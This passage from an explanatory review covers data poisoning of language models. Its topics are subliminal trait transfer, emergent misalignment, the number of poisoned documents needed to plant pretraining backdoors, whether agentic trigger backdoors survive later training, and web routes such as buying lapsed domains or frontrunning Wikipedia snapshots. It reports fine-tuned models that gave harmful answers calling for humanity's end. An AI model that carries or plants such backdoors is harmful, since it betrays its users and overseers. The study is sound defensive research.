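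*PoisonForge* found no effect of size, which seems to contradict these results, but it compared models across families, whereas Bowen and colleagues compared sizes within each series. Within families, the *PoisonForge* averages mostly rise with size. For Qwen-2 they rise from 30.1 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 52.2 per cent at 14 billion, then fall slightly to 47.6 per cent at 32 billion. For Gemma-2 they fall slightly, from 38.4 per cent at 2 billion to 35.8 per cent at 9 billion, and Bowen and colleagues also found a decrease for that series.

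The effect of model size also depends on the behaviour being implanted. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to misjudge texts containing the chosen name. When the attack instead used wrong answers to make models fail at any task involving the name, performance fell by 36.9 points for a model with 770 million parameters and by 25.0 points for one with 11 billion. Greater size therefore seems to make some kinds of poisoning easier, but it does not reliably predict how vulnerable a particular model is.

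### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In most of these experiments, researchers acted as the attacker and decided what the model should learn. In 2025, researchers in two lines of work found that fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody would expect from reading the data, even without an attacker.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the first effect, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When they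 ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

This could happen by accident because developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out that a student could acquire harmful behaviour from a teacher even if the training data contained no harmful output.

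Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, which depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that learning the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For some training input, let $J$ be the matrix that shows how much each output of the original model changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\alpha J^\top J\Delta$. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change is

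$$\Delta \cdot \alpha J^\top J \Delta = \alpha\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. With two weights, $J = (1, 2)$ and $\Delta = (0.3, 0.1)$, the outputs differ by 0.5, the student's step is $\alpha(0.5, 1)$, and its dot product with $\Delta$ is $0.25\alpha$. If the student has different starting weights, a different matrix replaces one of the $J$s, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

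The argument covers a teacher that acquired its trait through training, but a teacher that is only following an instruction has not changed its weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a looser explanation that covers both. In this account, the preference for owls shifts the numbers in a way that depends on the network's details, and a student needs the same internal structure to connect that shift with owls. This would explain why shuffling the numbers within each answer removed the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.

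The calculation also covers only one step. Kitkana and Arora tested longer training on a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student was then trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. Its training steps were only very slightly aligned with learning the digits, but the alignment was positive 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

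A shared starting model greatly helps a teacher's preference pass to a student, but it is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, mostly used small models with 160 million parameters and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. With identical starting models, 97 per cent of students passed this test, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 per cent passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points and a largest rise of 61.

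Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest at middling LoRA ranks. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned the teacher's animal in 50 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13 per cent with none. Feng and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened as rank increased, rather than peaking at middling ranks. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when there was far more data,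 so the effect is not confined to LoRA.

These experiments mostly concern simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method had a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and failed when the trait was a claim about how two things are related. An attacker who used number lists would do best with a copy of the victim's original model. However, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that uses ordinary written answers instead.

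### Narrow data, broad changes

The second effect, emergent misalignment, is a change in behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers called for the end of humanity.

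As a control, Betley and colleagues presented almost the same code as material for a security course, and the broad change largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This suggests that the model responds to what the examples imply about the person who would write them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) similarly suggests that models learn personas, or types of people, from their training text. In support of this, the 2026 paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that were present before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misaligned answers.

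An expert could recognise insecure code as bad data, but later studies found similar effects from examples that are individually harmless. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on nineteenth-century bird names that are no longer used. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in general conversation. Each training answer was a real historical bird name, and only the collection as a whole pointed to a period.

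How often this happens by accident is hard to say, because results vary so much between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they recorded

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

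so that 0 means no change and 1 means the behaviour appears every time. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to size. Both extremes need caution. LoRA may have had little grip on the first model because of its unusual design, and the second also lost almost 7 points on tests of general ability, which can make answers look worse. Each combination had only one training run. Models trained on matching examples with good answers showed almost no change, so the content of the answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, was responsible. Insecure code had little effect here on the questions from the original study, with an average misalignment rate of 0.00.

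Clarke and colleagues found that the rest of the dataset can determine whether poisoned examples work. In one experiment, poisoned examples that shared a particular feature had no measurable effect by themselves. When the researchers left those examples unchanged and added clean examples of the same task without the feature, the model showed the unwanted trait in 72 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions that contained the feature.

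Their explanation is a simple regression. Let the strength of the trait be $a \times \text{task} + b \times \text{feature}$, where task and feature are each 1 if present and 0 if not. Both are always present in the poisoned examples, so the data establish only that $a + b = 1$, and training tends to put the weight on the task. The trait therefore stays hidden on unrelated questions, which don't involve the task. Adding clean examples, which have the task without the trait, pushes $a$ towards 0 and $b$ towards 1, so the feature becomes a trigger.

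The same thing can happen when a developer is trying to make a model safer. Some developers who have to train on examples of cheating add an instruction that openly asks for it, so that the model will not cheat unless asked. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on such examples, and its rate of misaligned answers under that instruction stayed at about 7 per cent. When they mixed in well-behaved examples under a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 16 per cent, while the rate under the normal one did not change. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude it is safe.

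## How many poisoned documents does pretraining take, and do the effects last?

Ten poisoned examples are 1 per cent of a thousand-example fine-tuning set, but their share of a pretraining corpus of billions or trillions of tokens would be close to zero. Until 2025, studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, so poisoning a larger model, which is usually trained on more data, would take more planted text.

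Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this share at 0.1 per cent, or one billion tokens in every trillion. They considered it realistic because an attacker might reach it by editing Wikipedia alone. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots with fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. In separate runs, the poisoned documents taught the models one of four behaviours:

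- writing gibberish when a trigger was present
- repeating the prompt, which may contain confidential instructions, when a trigger was present
- answering harmful requests when a trigger was present
- favouring a chosen product or a false statement over the alternative, with no trigger

All of these except answering harmful requests survived the clean training. Models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish on up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger, and were indistinguishable from clean models without it. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did. Poisoned models also favoured the planted products and falsehoods more often than clean models did. Safety training removed the backdoor for harmful requests, although the trigger still made many answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues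 suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn such a complex pattern, so a more capable model might keep it.

They also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly survived when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, but not at 0.0001 per cent. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent was always one million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether success depended on the proportion of poison or the total amount.

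### A near-constant number of documents

The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. A widely used estimate from 2022, known as the Chinchilla rule, is that about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a given amount of computing power. If $D$ is the number of training tokens, $L$ the average length of a poisoned document and $r$ the poison rate, the poison count is

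$$n = \frac{rD}{L}$$

If attackers need a fixed rate $r$, then $n$ has to grow in proportion to $D$. Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping $n$ the same while $D$ grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the amount of text set by the Chinchilla rule, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

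The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, of which the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent. The table compares 250 documents with the number that a fixed rate of 0.1 per cent would require, assuming documents of the same length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | Rate with 250 documents |
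|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The planted behaviour was again to write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

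$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $t$. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the results. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

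Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and took part in the study, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. With 500 poisoned documents, it appeared at about the same stage in all four model sizes, between a quarter and just over half of the way through training, when the models had seen roughly 125 to 275 of the documents. With 250 documents, the sizes differed more. The 2-billion-parameter model changed first, about 45 per cent of the way through training. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, changed last, at about 75 per cent, and ended with a weaker effect, an increase of about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. The number of documents needed was therefore nearly constant across model sizes, but not identical.

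The larger models were also trained on more clean data, so the comparison across sizes doesn't separate the effects of model size and clean data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and twice the usual data varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a single model size, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

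Even so, these runs used at most 40 tokens per parameter and at most 260 billion tokens each. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. In a dataset that large, 250 documents of this length would make up about 0.000003 per cent, far below the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, so Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its pretraining, using data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

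Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 that already follows instructions, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

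To describe how weakly success depends on the size of the dataset, they searched for a simple equation that fitted the results. For the Llama experiments they found

$$s = 0.86 \times m^{-0.86^{\,n}}$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate, $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $n$ is the poison count. According to this equation, a success rate of 50 per cent takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000, and about 20 among 100,000. A dataset 100 times as large therefore adds only about three to the count. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so this one is a summary of their experiments rather than a law for larger datasets.

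### When the poison rate matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data in which they had corrupted a known share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained only on clean data:

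$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

The damage $\Delta$ therefore followed a power law in the poison rate. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if $a$ is 1 and quadruples it if $a$ is 2. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training, and both were higher for larger models when the researchers compared sizes at a set point in training.

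A simple example shows why the rate matters here. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0 for clean data and 1 for poisoned data, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. Training on a mixture with poison rate $\varepsilon$ minimises $(1-\varepsilon)\theta^2 + \varepsilon(\theta-1)^2$, which gives $\theta = \varepsilon$. The loss on clean data then rises by $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.0001 at a rate of 1 per cent and 0.0004 at 2 per cent. Adding clean data lowers $\varepsilon$, so it reduces the damage even if the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

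Halder and colleagues proved that a broad class of smooth training problems also has an exponent of 2, but the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers. They propose that this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language. They showed that this can produce such exponents in a simplified, exactly solvable model, but they treat the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

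A backdoor differs because clean text rarely contains the trigger. Clean text may therefore do little to constrain the model's response to the trigger, just as the clean digit images did little to constrain the weight for the dark corner pixel. If so, adding more clean text will not undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

However, research on memorisation suggests that clean data can weaken what a model has learned from a few texts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the data, repeating each text up to 256 times. Models memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared in the smaller corpus, so in this case the text's share of the data mattered. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models,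 they inserted the texts during different phases of pretraining and found that models could forget texts that stopped appearing in the data.

These results may be compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, because memorising a particular passage is a different task from learning to give one kind of response to a trigger. The amount of training also differed, with Wei and colleagues using up to 22 times the Chinchilla amount of data for their smaller model and Souly and colleagues using at most twice that amount.

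A simple model of forgetting shows how both results could be true. Suppose that each poisoned example strengthens the link between a trigger and a response by $\delta$, while every training example weakens the link by a small fraction $\lambda$. If $n$ poisoned examples are evenly spaced among $D$ training examples, the strength of the link at the end is about

$$w = n\delta \; \frac{1-e^{-\lambda D}}{\lambda D}$$

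When $\lambda D$ is small, the fraction is close to 1 and $w$ is about $n\delta$, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. When $\lambda D$ is large, $w$ is about $(n/D) \times (\delta/\lambda)$, so their share of the training set matters. Suppose there are 250 poisoned examples and the training set grows from 1 million to 10 million examples. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-8}$, the strength falls only from 249$\delta$ to 238$\delta$. If $\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$, it falls from 158$\delta$ to 25$\delta$. Real networks don't forget in such a regular way, but the example shows why a number of poisoned examples that works for one dataset size may not work for a much larger one.

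Models' limited capacity is another reason the rate could matter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none when biographies made up 30 per cent of the data or less, but learned about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent.

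They explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity $M$ to divide between web text and biographies. In simplified form, suppose the loss on web text is $AM^{-a}$. Using a little more capacity for web text then lowers the loss at a rate of $aAM^{-(a+1)}$, while using it for biographies lowers the loss in proportion to their share of the data. Learning the biographies therefore lowers the loss more only if their share exceeds a threshold proportional to $M^{-(a+1)}$, which is lower for larger models. If $a$ were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower.

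A backdoor with one fixed response probably needs very little capacity, so this threshold may not apply to it. The threshold could matter more for an attacker who wanted to plant many separate facts or a complicated behaviour. But the experiments only suggest a possible mechanism, because these biographies were not poison and made up at least 10 per cent of the data.

The number of poisoned documents is therefore a better measure of the threat from a simple backdoor, and their share of the training data is a better measure of general damage. Neither measures how hard it is to get text into the training data, which Anthropic argues has always limited attackers more than the exact number of examples they need. The number of documents is also an imprecise measure of how much poisoned text a model has been trained on, since documents vary in length.

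### Do backdoors survive later training?

Users rarely interact with a model straight after pretraining, so a planted behaviour matters most if it survives the later stages. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, and at different speeds in different models, although all had started with success rates near 100 per cent. In one experiment, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each equal drop took several times as many steps as the last.

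Clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor more completely. Training Llama on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. In another test, Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor might not have any like them.

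Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic later training. Their finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, not to finished chatbots.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive a longer series of training stages. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including poisoned documents that linked a trigger to a fixed command chosen by the attacker. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. This training consisted of fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

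One kind of trigger can occur naturally in a user's request, so the attacker does not have to do anything once the agent is in use. The other does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

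| Parameters | Trigger that can occur naturally | Trigger that an attacker has to place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) |

The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but the smaller models' results varied so much between runs that their averages are uncertain. In the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate of the naturally occurring trigger, which was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After the later training, they never issued the command on a standard set of prompts without a trigger.

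The success rates are lower if each try counts separately. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 50.9 per cent of individual tries with the naturally occurring trigger, and in 1.8 per cent with the placed one. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in 32 is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For $p = 0.018$ this is about 44 per cent, but the measured figure was 10.5 per cent. The backdoor must therefore have worked mainly on a minority of prompts, and seldom or never on the rest. Counting at least one success in 32 tries is reasonable if an attacker has many chances and needs only one success. The rate per try is more informative for a single user on a single occasion.

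A poison rate of 0.1 per cent here means about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiments. When the researchers reduced the rate to 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Counting each try separately, it did so 0.07 per cent of the time. These figures come from a single training run with the placed trigger. The same prompts without the trigger never produced the command.

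The documents in this study averaged about 200 tokens, much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in theirs. A similar amount of poison had a far weaker effect in this study, but the behaviour was more complex and had to survive three further stages of training. With only 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs.

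They also trained models with 50,000 documents and the placed trigger. The success rates in 32 tries were 0.6 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model. The poison rate fell from 0.07 to 0.025 to 0.01 per cent as model size increased, because the larger models trained on more text. Success varied even though the number of documents was the same, and it did not rise or fall consistently with the poison rate or model size. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference, but the results do not support the idea that a fixed number of documents would plant such a behaviour at every model size.

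### A preference that fades

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, found a different pattern. The researchers estimated how much planted text would reach a training set, and ran a controlled experiment to test how such text would affect a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned text favoured one company over a competitor and used no trigger.

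To measure the effect, they gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the two company names were swapped, and recorded how often the model assigned the favoured version a higher probability. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
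|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the preference was about equally strong at every model size after pretraining. Fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples then removed more of it from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

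At the lower poison rate, 0.001 per cent, the shift after pretraining rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, so the same rate gave it about 520,000 tokens of poison, compared with 26,000 for the smallest. The larger shift could therefore be due to the model's size, the amount of poison, or both.

After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift was similar at both poisoning rates, although one was 100 times the other. When the researchers presented the poison as plainer text without conversation markers, the shift was 18.2 points after pretraining but −0.3 after fine-tuning, so no preference for the favoured company remained.

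### Why the results differ

Larger models showed more of the planted behaviour after all the later training in the agent study, but kept less of it in the brand study. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

The two studies measured survival differently. The brand study compared each model before and after fine-tuning to calculate how much of the shift remained. In the other study, the agents could not show the full backdoor straight after pretraining because they had not yet learned the format of the requests they would receive. With the naturally occurring trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had taught it a skill that the backdoor needed. Larger models may therefore have learned the link between trigger and behaviour better in pretraining, or become better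 at acting on it, without being more resistant to forgetting it.

The behaviours also differ in how much clean training opposes them. Ordinary conversations may contain comparisons and recommendations that weaken a brand preference, but they are unlikely to contain a trigger followed by a response other than the implanted one. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found. Of their four behaviours, only the backdoor for harmful requests, which safety training opposes most directly, did not survive. But their models also kept product preferences after fine-tuning and DPO at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, so the type of behaviour does not fully explain the difference.

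The amount of training varied too. All the agents trained on 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, while the brand study used about 40 per parameter at every size. The studies' model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and their fine-tuning data differed.

Researchers therefore don't yet know whether larger models keep planted behaviour better. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size except when the planted behaviour was repeating prompts, to which larger models were more vulnerable. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by planting both a brand preference and a triggered action in the same models, then giving them the same later training. The experiment would also need to cover larger models and current training methods. Many developers now add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning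 in which a model trains on more carefully selected text. The agent study did not include this stage, and its researchers say its effect on poisoning is unknown.

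## How can poisoned text get from the web into a training set?

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put poisoned documents directly into the training data. Someone who publishes a web page cannot do that, because other people decide whether to collect the page and which parts to keep, and they discard most of what they collect.

### From web page to training text

Whoever can change a web page has the first chance to add poisoned text. This is usually the site's owner, but many sites let visitors post comments, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles.

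The next stage is crawling, in which software follows links and saves a copy of each page it visits. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, but many training sets start from the public archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one crawl of just over two weeks saved 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Only 479 million of the addresses were new, so many pages appear in the archive more than once. Site owners can block the crawler or ask it not to visit.

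After that, the developer of the model or dataset controls every step. Software first extracts the main text from each page's code and discards menus, headers and footers. Filters then remove unsuitable pages, and deduplication removes repeated ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for each step. The model's developers started with 104 Common Crawl archives.

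| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | Pages the crawler does not reach, and text outside the main content | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that are too short, too long or too repetitive | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion |
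| Removal of repeated passages | Long passages that recur, including within otherwise different pages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and sampling | Low-scoring pages, and some pages on topics the developer wants less of | 3.15 billion |

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a training set that includes only about one in 80 of the documents crawled. Many of the others were copies. The developers removed exact copies before most other filtering, which cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. Because deduplication keeps one copy of each document, it doesn't stop a poisoned page from getting in, but it limits what an attacker gains by publishing the same text in many places.

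### Addresses that change hands and snapshots that catch vandalism

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could get examples into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption on large datasets then in use and found two weaknesses. Both arise because content can change between when someone checks it and when someone copies it.

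The first attack affects datasets that are lists of web addresses. Many image collections take this form because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each entry gives an image's address and its caption or label, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put a different image at the same address, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different images.

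They measured how much of each of ten datasets was exposed. The table shows the share of images on domains whose registration had lapsed, and the minimum share that a buyer could have controlled by spending 1,000 US dollars on those domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On lapsed domains | Available for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
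| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

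Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out, because it had taken almost a year to compile and some of its domains had lapsed in that time. At 2023 prices, buying enough lapsed domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost 60 dollars.

To test whether people still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them and recorded the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

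They also simulated the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, which they used to train a model that matches images with text. For each of ten pictures, they changed 1,000 training images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The model then gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a similar test, an image-safety filter that relied on the model wrongly flagged about 90 per cent of the harmless pictures they targeted. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had really done this and found none.

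The second weakness affects datasets built from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia for developers to download and does not allow them to crawl its live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the timing was predictable enough for an attacker to edit an article shortly before it was copied. They call this frontrunning poisoning.

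Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles could have made it into a snapshot. They based this on 18 months of public edit records and made no edits themselves. The estimate assumes an attacker who tries to edit every article and is never blocked, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep any real attack well below it. In other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Those languages may also face a greater risk because multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

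These estimates describe a process that has since changed. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now tells users to replace the old copies with a new kind of export. Its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, also records a change to the old schedule of two snapshots a month. Any snapshot can capture an edit before someone reverses it, but the 6.5 per cent figure may not apply to the new exports.

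Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten datasets and to Wikimedia, which acknowledged the problem. The maintainers of six datasets then added digital fingerprints of the original images, so that anyone downloading an image can detect whether it has changed. FaceScrub and PubFig already had fingerprints, but most download tools did not check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no fingerprints.

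The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in those checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are reasonable. The finding was about how people distributed data, and it was valuable because it showed that an attacker needed little money or skill to exploit the missing checks.

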